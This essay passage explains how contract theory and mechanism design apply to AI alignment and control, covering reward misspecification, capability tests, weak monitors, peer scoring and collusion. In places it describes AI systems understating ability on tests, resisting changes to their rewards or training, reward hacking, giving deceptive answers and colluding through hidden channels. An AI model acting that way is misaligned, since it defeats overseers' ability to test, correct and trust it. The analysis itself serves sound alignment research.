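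Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this happens with every fixed reward that omits a valued feature, under two conditions. Pushing any feature far enough up or down must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad overall, as tends to happen when more of a good thing brings smaller benefits or costs more. An omitted feature must also be able to fall far enough to outweigh the gains elsewhere. The final state can then be worse than any level people care to name. (In the table nothing falls below zero, which limits the harm.)

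The proof starts from the state with the highest reward among those people would find acceptable. From there, the agent can lower an omitted feature slightly and free enough resources to raise a rewarded one, which increases its reward. The new state can't be acceptable, because its reward is higher than that of any acceptable state. An agent that gets as much reward as possible therefore ends up in an unacceptable state.

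Designers can also go wrong by including too much in the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a reward that gives credit for reaching a goal and a little for a useful step towards it. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points but then leaves the agent idle for 49 turns, while waiting one step short of it earns 5 points a turn. Going for the goal averages 2 points a turn, so the agent earns more by waiting forever.

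In one of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider for omissions from the reward, the agent keeps every omitted feature exactly as it was, so any gain in reward is a real gain. But the agent would have to know which features to leave alone, and designers who could list those features could have put them in the reward.

The other remedy is to keep changing the reward, as people renegotiate a contract. The designers reward whichever features would currently benefit most from extra resources, and switch when other features would benefit more. In the table, they would reward revenue and engagement until both reached 5 and then stop. This works if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the agent might sacrifice a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, the only plan that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. The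 agent must also let people change its reward, which Omohundro's chess robot had a reason to prevent.

### Agency rents and the dispute about catastrophe

Economists measure part of the cost of delegation by agency rents, the amount an agent earns beyond what it would need to do the job if the principal could watch. The following example is adapted from *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026). A gold miner finds either $2,000 or $500 of gold. Working hard costs him the equivalent of $10 and raises his chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. The owner can't see how hard he works, so she offers a bonus for the larger find. A $30 bonus is just enough, because hard work then raises his expected bonus from $10 to $20, which covers the cost of his effort. After the bonus, the owner's expected profit rises from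 $1,000 to $1,480. If she could watch him, she would need to pay only $10, so the other $10 of his expected bonus is his rent.

Rauba and colleagues see the same problem in systems where one AI model gives tasks to others. The supervising model doesn't see everything its helpers have read or how they reached their answers, and the helpers may have acquired aims of their own.

The size of these rents became an issue in a debate about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a future in which AI systems pursue what people can measure instead of what they want, and some begin to seek influence for themselves. The economist Robin Hanson replied that this was an ordinary agency problem. He argued that it would end in disaster only if agency rents were enormous, and he thought the economic literature was strong evidence against that.

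Christiano answered that his scenario needs only ordinary rents. Delegating work to AI could make people richer in absolute terms while AI systems gained a growing share of wealth and influence. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off unless the two countries come into conflict. Models of delegation can't predict whether such a conflict will happen, because they cover only what an agent earns from a job, not what it does with the earnings. For example, if an employee spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer, the loss isn't an agency rent.

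The literature is even less helpful on an older worry, that an AI system will do its task in a disastrous way nobody thought of. This would count as an agency failure, since the disaster would result from how the system did its assigned task. But almost all the models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Suppose someone rewards an AI system for reducing carbon dioxide and expects it to capture carbon, but the system also knows of a chemical reaction that would indirectly kill everyone. The economist Daniel Garrett, commenting on a similar example, suggested that economists may rarely study such cases because the result follows immediately from the assumptions. He warned against concluding from the literature that such cases can't happen.

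In 2020, two researchers examining this dispute looked for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent. They consulted several contract theorists and found two papers. Economists have had little reason to write more, since they usually study firms that know more than their workers or customers. Most models also assume that someone can enforce the contract, which might not be possible with a very powerful AI system.

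Hanson is right that nothing in this literature predicts a catastrophe, but that is weak evidence against one, because the literature mostly leaves out the situations people are worried about. It is more useful for predicting how much AI agents will gain from ordinary work. These gains, or rents, tend to rise as tasks become harder to monitor and to fall when many similar agents compete, as copies of an AI model easily could.

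### Contracts for agents with unknown options

One branch of contract theory does allow for actions the principal has never thought of. In 2015 Gabriel Carroll studied a principal who knows some of the agent's options, suspects there are others, and wants the contract with the best guaranteed result whatever those others are. He proved that the best contract is linear, meaning the agent gets a fixed share of the output.

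Suppose a shop owner knows one way for her salesman to work, which brings in $50 or $150 with equal chance and takes effort worth $16 to him. If she paid him $40 whenever sales reached $50, she would expect to keep $60 on average, and he would be $24 better off. But if he knows a trick that always brings in exactly $50 without any effort, he will use it and still collect the $40, leaving her with $10.

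If she gives him 40% of sales, he again gains $24 on average from working as she expects. The trick would now earn him only $20, so he doesn't use it. He will switch to another method only if it pays him at least $24 on average, which means average sales must be at least $60, of which she keeps at least $36. She can be sure of this without knowing anything about the other methods, and no other contract guarantees her more.

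The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* points out that Carroll's result assumes the agent has no action, such as sabotage, that could severely harm the principal. For example, suppose the salesman knows an effortless shortcut that brings in $100 of sales 99% of the time but otherwise destroys $10,000 of stock, and he has no savings to pay for the damage. The shortcut earns him $39.60 on average, so he takes it, and the owner now loses about $41 on average.

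People's greatest fear about advanced AI is severe harm, so AISI doesn't want to assume it away. It asks researchers to find the best contract for cases where making an agent less likely to cause harm also makes it less useful. Carroll's approach still seems a better starting point than most of the literature, because it assumes that the agent may have options the principal doesn't know about.

### What law and custom add

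A person who agrees to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in her path, even if nobody mentioned vases when she took the job. A robot that earns reward only for moving boxes will ignore the vase and may knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference to the unwritten terms that law and custom add to human contracts. If she breaks the vase, she might have to pay for it or lose her job, other people might think badly of her, and she would probably feel guilty. Her employer knows this too, which makes him willing to hire her on such an incomplete agreement.

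A rule against breaking vases would not be enough. If the boxes contain medical equipment for injured patients, nobody will mind a broken vase, unless it is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that giving an AI system a list of a community's values is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They therefore want the system to predict what the community would condemn in the situation at hand, and to count that against an action, much as a person's conscience does.

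Language models have since become much better at such predictions. They are trained on vast amounts of human writing, including law and advice on manners, and can usually explain when to walk round the vase. It is less certain that they will act accordingly. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code. After this training, the model also suggested that a user who was having trouble with their spouse hire an assassin, though it could presumably still explain that people condemn murder.

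AI agents also don't face the outside penalties that hold people to unwritten terms. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents have no legal identity and no assets for a court to seize. Governments could make the person who registers an agent responsible for what it does, but the law seldom holds people liable for what they could neither foresee nor control. Governments could also treat agents as legal persons with their own property, like corporations, but a fine would then deter an agent only if losing the money interfered with its goals.

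### Where the comparison with employment breaks down

An employer mostly takes a worker's tastes as given and uses pay to make the job worth doing. Training an AI system changes the system itself, by making behaviour that scored well more likely in future. Most people dislike work, but Hadfield and Koh note that designers can in principle build agents with no wish to shirk. Much of contract theory exists to deal with shirking, so this would be a large advantage. But AISI warns that a system which knows it is in training may want to avoid being changed and choose its behaviour accordingly. An employee has less reason to hide her tastes, because her employer can't rewrite them.

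Pay also costs the employer money. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) builds on the standard model, in which the principal receives what the agent produces minus what she pays for it. A reward in training is only a number, so designers can exaggerate it without spending more.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, show that rewards that exaggerate a user's preferences can serve the user better than rewards that match them. Suppose a model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and a user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. Developers usually limit how far a reward can move a model from its original behaviour, to keep its answers coherent. With a typical limit, rewards of 1 and 2, which match the user's values, raise the share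 of neutral answers to only 23%, for an average value of 1.23. Rewards of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%, for an average value of 1.69.

Wang and colleagues prove that when rewards must stay between zero and some maximum, the best scheme gives the maximum reward to every answer above a certain value and nothing to any answer below it. An employer who exaggerated a bonus this way would have to pay it. AI designers face a different limit, because very large rewards push the model towards incoherent answers and reward hacking.

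A worker can also turn a job down, so an employer has to offer terms she will accept, and often has to pay her to accept new ones. Developers don't have to do either, because an AI system can't decline to be trained and they can retrain it when they want to change the terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought that if systems became able to resist, people might have to compensate them for giving up their old rewards.

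Once an AI system is in use, it may not even be clear who the agent is. A user who pays for results gives an incentive to the company that runs the model, and *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) acknowledges that treating AI agents as if they wanted money partly conflates them with their providers. The incentive can still be useful. For example, a provider that charges by the length of an answer may be tempted to save money by secretly using a cheaper model, and paying for quality instead can remove that temptation. But the incentive affects the model only if the company passes it on through training or instructions. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes measuring how much an agent's behaviour changes with the terms on offer, since a contract gives no incentive to an agent that can't respond to it.

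Employers can usually assume that workers want money and free time, even if they know little else about them. Developers can't assume as much about an AI system. They know which reward they used in training, but, as Hadfield and Koh stress, they can't be sure what the trained system is trying to achieve.

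## The case for designing incentives for AI agents whose preferences are unknown

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies rules that lead agents with private information, including about their own preferences, to produce an outcome the designer wants. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies it to AI systems whose preferences, abilities and information are all hidden from the designer. The paper doesn't try to explain how such a system works inside, and compares this to an auctioneer, who can raise money without understanding how a bidder's brain produces a bid.

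### Choosing the rules

Concern with incentives is old. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, traces economics back to a dialogue by Xenophon in which a model citizen goes out to his farm to monitor and motivate his workers. According to the Nobel Prize's *Mechanism design theory*, the modern field studies which rules of the game best achieve a given objective.

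Suppose a seller wants a painting to go to whoever values it most. Anna values it at $100 and Ben at $70, but the seller knows neither number. If the winner pays their own bid, both have a reason to bid low. Suppose instead that the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If both bid their true values, Anna wins and pays $70. Bidding $80 would change nothing for her, and bidding $60 would lose her a painting she values at $30 more than its price. Ben could win only by bidding over $100, and he would then pay $100 for a painting he values at $70. Both do best by bidding their true values. Rules are incentive compatible when each agent does best by reporting truthfully and acting as asked.

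The revelation principle makes the search through endless possible rules manageable. Whatever a set of rules achieves in equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour, the designer can also achieve with rules under which everyone honestly reports their private information. Suppose that in an auction where the winner pays their own bid, each bidder's best plan is to bid half of what the painting is worth to them. The seller could instead ask bidders for their true values and enter half of each as a bid. Lying to the seller would have the same effect as changing a bid in the original auction, so no bidder would gain by it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits the first version of the principle to Gibbard in 1973 and the most general one to Myerson.

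### What the AI can hide

Bergemann and colleagues describe an AI by its preferences, the actions it can carry out, its beliefs about the world and how well it can observe the world. The designer commits to a rule in advance, and then:

1. The AI makes a report about itself.
2. The rule assigns it a plan, which gives an action for each thing it might go on to learn, and a reward for each action. A ban counts as an infinitely bad reward.
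3. The AI learns something about its situation.
4. It acts, and receives its own payoff from the action plus the reward.

The report can be anything the designer uses to decide what to allow next, including a test score, a proposal submitted for approval or a record of work on probation. The leading AI companies already publish policies that tie a model's release to its test results, and each policy is a mechanism in the economists' sense.

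A system might misreport because it has worked out that its score will affect how people treat it. Misreporting can also arise without that understanding. If developers retrain the systems they catch misbehaving and keep the rest, habits the developers don't notice will survive even though no system planned them.

An AI can misreport its ability on a test in only one direction, by failing when it could have passed. Similarly, a fluent French speaker can pretend not to know the language, but someone who doesn't know it can't fake a conversation. A high score therefore proves a minimum level of ability, but a low score is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing.

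### Honesty and obedience

Bidders in the auction have nothing left to do once they have bid. An AI still has to act after it reports its preferences, so the rule must make it want to follow the plan it is given as well as tell the truth. The rule must also deter the AI from lying and then disobeying, because it could gain from doing both even if it would not gain from either alone.

Suppose an AI can do a small job, which is worth 1 to it, or a big one, which is worth 3. The designer wants only the small job done, but her rule bans the big job only for systems that report being able to do it. An able system that reports honestly gets 1, while one that understates its ability can do the big job and get 3. If she bans the big job after either report, an able system gets 1 whether or not it understates its ability, so it no longer gains by doing so. A system that really is less able loses nothing,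 since it could never have done the big job.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that a version of the revelation principle still holds. Any outcome that a rule can achieve can also be achieved by a rule under which every system reports honestly and follows a plan it can carry out. The proof adds one step to the auction argument. A more capable system can send any message or pass any test that a weaker one can, so any lie it could tell under the honest rule was already available under the original rule, where lying didn't benefit it.

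### Which plans rewards can support

Suppose an AI repairs software. The designer can see which repair it makes but not how serious the flaw was. She wants a quick fix for small flaws and a full repair for serious ones. The AI's own payoffs are:

| | Quick fix | Full repair |
|---|---|---|
| Small flaw | 3 | 6 |
| Serious flaw | 2 | 7 |

Without a bonus, the AI would always make a full repair. A bonus for quick fixes must be at least 3 for the AI to choose them for small flaws, and at most 5 for it to keep making full repairs of serious flaws, so a bonus of 4 works. If a full repair of a serious flaw were worth only 4 to the AI, the bonus would have to be at least 3 and at most 2, so no bonus could get the AI to make quick fixes for small flaws and full repairs for serious ones.

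The general condition is called cyclical monotonicity. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be things the AI might learn, let aₖ be the action the designer wants after sₖ, and let U be the AI's own payoff before rewards. Some reward supports the plan exactly when, for every cycle of signals that returns to its start,

Σ [U(aₖ, sₖ) − U(aₖ₊₁, sₖ)] ≥ 0.

The AI must not gain in total, by its own preferences, from swapping the planned actions around the cycle. In the table the sum is (3 − 6) + (7 − 2) = 2, so the plan passes. With the lower payoff the sum is (3 − 6) + (4 − 2) = −1, so the plan fails. Rewards can't fix this, because every action appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so its reward cancels out.

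Honest reporting requires a similar condition on cycles of reports. The AI's payoff from a false report is the most it could get by making that report and then acting however it likes. The condition applies only to cycles in which each system can pass for the next. If systems differ strictly in ability, there are no such cycles, because a weaker system cannot pass for a more able one. A large enough bonus for passing a harder test will therefore always make them report their ability honestly. Systems with equal abilities but different aims can pass for one another, so for them the condition is a real restriction. A computer can quickly check whether a given plan meets both conditions, but finding the best plan is much harder.

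### How much freedom to give

Often the designer can only permit or forbid actions. Bergemann and colleagues study this with a standard model of delegation. The right action is a number between 0 and 1, such as the size of a dose, and every value is equally likely. Only the AI can see the right action. The designer's loss is the square of the distance between the right action and the one taken. An AI with a bias of 0.25 aims 0.25 above the right action.

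| Rule | Average squared loss |
|---|---|
| The AI acts freely | 0.0625 |
| The AI may not go above 0.75 | 0.0417 |
| A person always picks 0.5 | 0.0833 |

When the right action is 0.3, the AI picks 0.55 with or without the cap. When it is 0.7, the AI would pick 0.95 without the cap, but the cap limits it to 0.75, which is only 0.05 too high. When it is 0.95, the cap does harm because it makes the AI's choice 0.2 too low.

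The cap constrains the AI only when the right action is above 0.5. Over that range, the AI's errors are spread evenly from 0.25 too high to 0.25 too low, so they average zero. A looser cap would make the AI's constrained choices too high on average, and a tighter one would make them too low. In general, the best cap is 1 minus the bias. At a bias of 0.5, the cap is 0.5 and the AI always picks 0.5, so it does no better than a person who chooses without seeing the right action.

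### When testing helps

If the designer doesn't know which AI she has, she might test it first and set the cap based on its score. In the model, ability is the highest action a system can take, and bias depends on ability in a way the designer knows. Whether the test helps depends on how bias and ability are related.

| | Weaker system (ability 0.6) | Abler system (ability 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Abler systems are more biased | Bias 0.1, ideal cap 0.6 | Bias 0.5, ideal cap 0.5 |
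| Abler systems are less biased | Bias 0.5, ideal cap 0.5 | Bias 0.1, ideal cap 0.9 |

(A bias of 0.1 would call for a cap of 0.9, but the weaker system can't go above 0.6 anyway.)

In the top row, the abler system would get a cap of 0.5 if it reported honestly and 0.6 if it pretended to be the weaker one. It prefers the higher cap, so it understates its ability. To prevent this, the designer has to set the abler system's cap at least as high as the weaker one's. If the two systems are equally likely, her best choice is a cap of 0.6 for both, which she could have set without a test. Her average loss is then 0.0573, compared with 0.0550 if she could tell the systems apart.

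In the bottom row, the more capable system has no reason to pretend to be the weaker one, because doing so would get it a tighter cap. The weaker system would prefer the looser cap but can't pass the test. So the designer does as well as she would with full information.

Bergemann and colleagues prove the general result for a continuous range of abilities. Testing is as good as full knowledge exactly when the ideal cap never falls as ability rises. If bias always rises with ability, testing is no better than one cap for all. If bias is greatest among systems of middling ability, the designer should give a group of them the same cap and set a higher one for systems that prove they are more able than that group.

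Whether more capable AI will be better or worse aligned is a major point of disagreement, and the theorem takes the answer as given. A designer who wrongly expects capable systems to be well aligned would set a cap of 0.9 for a system with a bias of 0.5. Her loss would be 0.142, far more than if a person picked 0.5 every time.

The bad result in the top row also depends on caps being the designer's only tool. The abler system's average loss is 0.333 under a cap of 0.5 and 0.243 under a cap of 0.6. A reward worth 0.091 to it for passing the harder test would outweigh that difference and keep it honest, and the weaker system could not collect the reward. So the case for testing is stronger than the example suggests, provided the designer can safely give the AI something it wants.

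### Average bias and uncertainty about bias

Suppose now that every system can take any action, and the designer knows only how likely each bias is. If she lets the AI act freely, her expected loss is the average of the squared bias, which equals

(average bias)² + variance of the bias.

Bergemann and colleagues call a low average bias "alignment" and a low variance in that bias "interpretability", because a designer who understands a training method can better predict the bias it will produce. When the system has full freedom, its expected loss is the square of the average bias plus the variance. If the bias is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, the average is 0.3 and the variance is 0.01, so the expected loss is 0.3² + 0.01 = 0.10.

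An optimal rule caps the AI at 1 minus the square root of that sum, here 0.684, as long as no possible bias is higher than the cap. The designer gains nothing by asking the AI how biased it is and offering a choice of rules, because the most biased systems value extra freedom most, and the designer wants to give them the least.

The cap also changes the loss from uncertainty about the AI's bias. The table compares an AI whose bias is known with one whose bias is equally likely to be 0.1 higher or 0.1 lower.

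| Average bias | Loss under the best cap, bias certain | Loss under the best cap, bias uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0293 | 0.0332 |
| 0.3 | 0.0540 | 0.0549 |
| 0.4 | 0.0747 | 0.0726 |

Under full freedom, the uncertainty would add 0.01 to the loss in every row. Under the cap it adds less, because the cap limits the damage when the bias turns out high and leaves the AI most of its freedom when the bias turns out low. In the last row, the uncertainty reduces the loss. It adds most to the loss when the average bias is small, so reducing the uncertainty becomes more worthwhile as the average bias falls.

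A designer who plans to use a cap may therefore prefer a different training method. In one example, the designer chooses from a range of methods in which a lower average bias comes with more uncertainty. She picks a method with an average bias of about 0.31 and a standard deviation of about 0.11 if the AI will act freely, but one with an average of about 0.28 and a standard deviation of about 0.20, almost twice as large, if she can cap it.

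The last row of the table shows that the designer does better with a gamble between biases of 0.3 and 0.5 than with a certain bias of 0.4. It doesn't follow that understanding an AI can do harm. If she could study the particular system and learn which bias it has, she could set the cap to match, and her expected loss would fall from 0.0726 to 0.0687. Most interpretability research aims at this kind of knowledge, which can't hurt her in this model.

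All of this assumes the designer can say how likely each bias is. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) considers a designer who knows only that the bias is upward and below some limit, and who wants the best guarantee. Her best rule involves some randomness, and it is the same rule she would use if she knew the bias was at the limit.

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) study yes-or-no decisions, where the designer can't cap the size of an action. Suppose 50 of 100 patients would benefit from a treatment and the other 50 would suffer equal harm. The designer can fix the number treated at 50 and let the AI choose the patients. A well-informed AI that shares her aims produces a net benefit of 50, and a hostile one produces a net harm of 50. If she also restricts the AI's data so that every patient's chance of benefit appears to be between 30% and 70%, the possible net benefit and net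 harm both shrink to 20. They find that a cautious designer should rely on the AI only in groups where the treatment helps about half the patients, since that is where she is least sure what to do herself.

### AIs that check one another

With two or more AIs, the designer can use one's report to check another's. Suppose two AIs review a program, and each would like to see it released. Half of all programs are safe, and then neither AI finds a fault. If a program is unsafe, exactly one of them finds the fault, and each is equally likely to be the one. The designer wants to release only safe programs. Adapted to this story, a worked example by Bergemann and colleagues scores each AI's report as follows:

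| An AI's own report | The other reports no fault | The other reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Fault | 1 | −1 |

An AI that has found nothing thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other has found nothing either. Its average score is 5/9 if it reports honestly and 1/3 if it raises a false alarm. An AI that has found a fault knows that the other hasn't, so it scores 1 for reporting honestly and 7/9 for staying silent. Honesty therefore scores 2/9 more in both cases. The designer also bans every action except the right one for the reports she receives, and sets rewards that cancel the AIs' preference for release.

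Under the general theorem, a designer with unlimited rewards can get the AIs to follow any plan they are able to carry out, provided each type of AI has different beliefs about the others. She does this by making the scores large enough to outweigh whatever the AIs would gain by lying. But she has to know exactly what each type believes about the others, which is a demanding requirement when the AIs' aims are unknown. Bergemann and colleagues present the result as a benchmark.

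*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) tests a version in which the designer doesn't need to know the correct answer. A small language model, the "expert", predicts one model's answer to a question, first without seeing another model's answer and then after seeing it. That other model scores well if its answer improved the prediction. If all the models have the same background beliefs, honest answering is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher score.

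In the main experiment, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to favour answers with high peer scores. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. When the researchers asked models to judge answers directly, the judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer scoring still worked when the size gap was over a hundredfold.

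Peer scores correlated well with accuracy in mathematics and physics, hardly at all in the humanities, and negatively in general knowledge. In a test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the deceptive models scored higher than the honest ones whenever they made up at least half the group. Results were better with a much smaller expert, but mixed when three of the four models were deceptive.

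### Coupled rewards and competition

A designer can also make each AI's reward depend on what another AI does. Suppose two AIs each choose an action, and the designer knows that their biases are equal and opposite but not how large they are. If the biases are 0.2 and −0.2, the AIs acting freely would go 0.2 too high and 0.2 too low. If she fines each of them 4.5 times the square of the gap between their actions, in equilibrium they go only 0.02 too high and 0.02 too low, and the total squared loss falls from 0.08 to 0.0008. A larger fine would reduce the errors further.

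Bergemann and colleagues prove this for any known relationship in which one bias falls as the other rises. Simply fining the AIs for disagreeing is not enough in general, because they could agree on the wrong action. The researchers design the rewards so that the small remaining gap reveals both biases, and the rewards then correct for them. The equilibrium is also unique.

The fine's effect depends mostly on the known relationship between the two biases. If both biases were 0.2, the fine would change nothing, since the two AIs would already agree on an action 0.2 too high. Systems trained on similar data by similar methods may well be biased in the same direction. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to couple rewards when the biases are unrelated.

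Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, rely on a similar kind of variety. Suppose each medical AI favours one company's drugs, but they all also prefer better treatment. If every company has a model, the favouritism cancels out, and a doctor's aims equal the average of the models' aims. Now suppose she tries them all and signs up with the best. If she could still do much better, so could at least one company, because her payoff is an average of theirs. That company could win her business with a more helpful model. In equilibrium, therefore, she does nearly as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model. Collina and colleagues also found that a weighted mix of language models' answers to public opinion surveys was closer to people's answers than any single model's. That supports the idea that models err in different directions, at least on survey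 questions.

### A weak AI in charge of a strong one

Companies increasingly use a weaker, more trusted AI to supervise a stronger one. Suppose the monitor can see the stronger AI's bias but has a bias of 0.1 itself. The designer's loss depends on how much power the monitor has:

| What the monitor decides | Loss if the stronger AI is unbiased | Loss if its bias is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the AI may act at all | 0 | 0.09 |
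| Which actions it may take | 0.0027 | 0.0633 |
| Its rewards | 0.01 | 0.01 |

A monitor that controls the rewards can cancel the stronger AI's bias, but it introduces its own bias. If the chance of a biased AI is below about 9%, simple approval is best. Between about 9% and 12%, the designer should choose the permitted actions, and above about 12%, the designer should let the monitor set the rewards.

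Bergemann and colleagues also design a list of reward schedules for the monitor to choose from. The list removes both biases, even if the designer knows only a limit on the monitor's bias. Each schedule cancels one possible bias of the stronger AI. It also makes some wildly wrong action so attractive that the stronger AI will sometimes take it if the monitor has picked the wrong schedule. The monitor dislikes such actions more than it likes getting its own way, so it picks the schedule that cancels the stronger AI's actual bias.

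This approach is clever but fragile. If the monitor mistakenly puts the bias 0.05 too low, the AI takes the wild action 5% of the time. That makes the approach hard to recommend for a system that could do serious damage.

### What the results assume

The approach requires AIs to have stable preferences. Bergemann and colleagues think commercial pressure will make AI choices more consistent, but they accept that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, and they suggest interpreting their results as conditional on a given prompt. That is a large concession, because a designer tests an AI with one set of prompts and users supply others. A system with a bias of 0.1 in testing and 0.5 in use would get the cap of 0.9, which is too generous.

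The designer must also keep her word. In the example where abler systems are more biased, an able system that reports honestly gets a cap of 0.6, but the designer learns from its report that 0.5 would be better. If the AI expects her to tighten the cap, it will pretend to be the weaker system. A company's published safety policy is a promise of this kind, and the company can rewrite it. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation*, by Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, shows that when the designer can't commit, testing helps only if the AI has imperfect recall, which can leave it unsure whether it is facing a test or the real task.

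Bergemann and colleagues' model has a single round of reporting and acting, although the action can be a whole sequence of steps. Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, extends it to relationships in which the AI's aims and abilities change and its behaviour in each period affects what it is allowed to do next. Designers can then use future permissions as rewards, which gives them a reason to grant autonomy in stages. But the designer in Tian's model still commits to the entire plan at the start.

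The economist Lynne Kiesling objects to this in Knowledge Problem's *What transactive energy already knows*. She wants systems that keep correcting themselves, and institutions that decide who may change the rules. Her model is a local electricity market in which household devices bid for power every few minutes and the price rises when they demand too much. In a year-long trial, the market cut peak demand by 15 to 17 percent. A reader replied that an AI agent could do permanent damage between one round of bidding and the next. A cap set in advance seems to be better protection than feedback against errors that are large or irreversible, though feedback suits small, reversible ones.

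Collusion is a more immediate problem. If the two AIs that review programs agree never to report a fault, every unsafe program is released and each AI scores 7/9 every time, compared with an average of 2/3 for honesty. This agreement isn't an equilibrium, because either AI could gain by breaking it. But AISI warns that AIs may find it easier than people to make binding commitments, for example by showing one another their code. Kiesling notes that the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had already coordinated through a hidden channel.

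Even without collusion, the designer may not get the equilibrium she wants. Suppose one of the two reviewers always reports a fault and the other never does. The first scores 1 and would score 7/9 if it changed its report, while the second scores 1/9 and would score −1. Neither gains by changing, so this is also an equilibrium, and no program is ever released under it. The revelation principle guarantees only that honest behaviour is one of the equilibria. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* describes this as a problem the principle leaves unsolved, and Bergemann and colleagues leave it for later work.

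Finally, Bergemann and colleagues call incentives "futile" if the designer can observe neither the AI's action nor the situation it acted in. A reader of *Alignment as equilibrium design*, a related proposal, made the same point about alignment in general. People also want AI to behave well when nobody can check, and for that they must rely on how its training generalises, or on something like moral character.

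## The case that preferences are the wrong foundation

Bergemann and colleagues treat an AI's preferences as unknown, but their designer knows what she wants. Most work on AI alignment makes a similar assumption about the people AI systems serve: they have preferences, and a good system satisfies them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this approach "preferentist" and attribute three claims to it:

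1. Preferences are an adequate representation of human values.
2. To be rational is to maximise the satisfaction of one's preferences.
3. AI systems should be aligned with the preferences of one or more people.

Researchers often rely on these claims without stating them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. The sample probably leans towards the approach the review criticises, because the papers were selected by tracing citations of four influential works, one of which introduced a method of learning from human preferences.

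### Choices, reasons and values

Suppose Maya and Tom both prefer the train to the plane. Maya is afraid of flying, while Tom wants to reduce his carbon emissions. Their travel records look the same, but if an airline introduced a zero-emission plane, Tom might take it and Maya would not. To predict their choices or help them, an assistant needs to know their reasons.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept, because it conveys only that one option is better than another. Honesty, beauty and health are "thick" concepts, which describe a thing as well as evaluate it. In their model, people construct preferences out of such values. They judge the options by each value, then weigh the values against one another where they can, and decide. Someone might have to choose between a democracy where she risks poverty and a richer country with no political freedom. She can easily say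 which country is freer and which is more secure, but if she has no way of trading freedom against security, she has a preferential gap.

People also make mistakes, so their choices are an unreliable guide even to their preferences. AI researchers usually allow for this with a formula called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a person chooses option c is

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)]).

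Here E[U(c)] is the option's expected utility, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0, she chooses at random. If one of two options is better by one unit of utility, she picks it 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3.

The formula treats mistakes as random, but many are systematic. Suppose a smoker who is trying to quit gives in to 95 of every 100 cravings. With β at 1, a system using the formula would infer that smoking is worth about 2.9 units more to him than abstaining, and might order cigarettes for him. Choices alone can't show that people pursue what they want. If we reverse the sign of β and of every utility, the predictions stay the same, so any record of choices also fits someone who tends to choose whatever she likes least. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time and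 attention, and giving more weight to decisions they thought about longer.

### Preferences as a standard

Against the second claim, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw on Thornley's and Petersen's defence of incomplete preferences and on the difficulty of computing perfectly coherent choices. Their more basic complaint is that expected utility theory gives no guidance on what to want. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about disagreements. If one group ranks free speech above removing harmful posts and another does the reverse, the two rankings omit everything the groups might say to persuade each other. The abolition of slavery would likewise appear as just another change in what people happened to prefer.

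Few decision theorists would disagree. The complaint matters mainly to people who hope to make an AI system behave well just by making it coherent.

The third claim has a practical difficulty, because people's preferences change and an AI system can help to change them. Suppose a user likes 60% of the videos that an app recommends. The app could learn more about her tastes until she likes 90%. Or it could show her so many outrage videos that she comes to want little else, and then she would like 90% of what it recommends. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that both cases do equally well by a standard based only on satisfying expressed preferences.

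One remedy is to aim for what a person would want if she were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this works when her preferences change because she has learned something. It helps less when she takes up a new way of life, or when she has adapted to poverty or addiction, because her old and new preferences may not differ in how well informed they are.

### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with norms suited to its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows exactly what its user wants, and it helps her think through a hard choice without pretending that one option is best. It respects her deeper values as well as her latest request, lets those values develop without manipulating them, and refuses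 to harm other people for her.

The people affected by a system should negotiate its norms. Most users, if asked, might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. Copyright holders could still reasonably object, and the negotiated rule might give them a veto.

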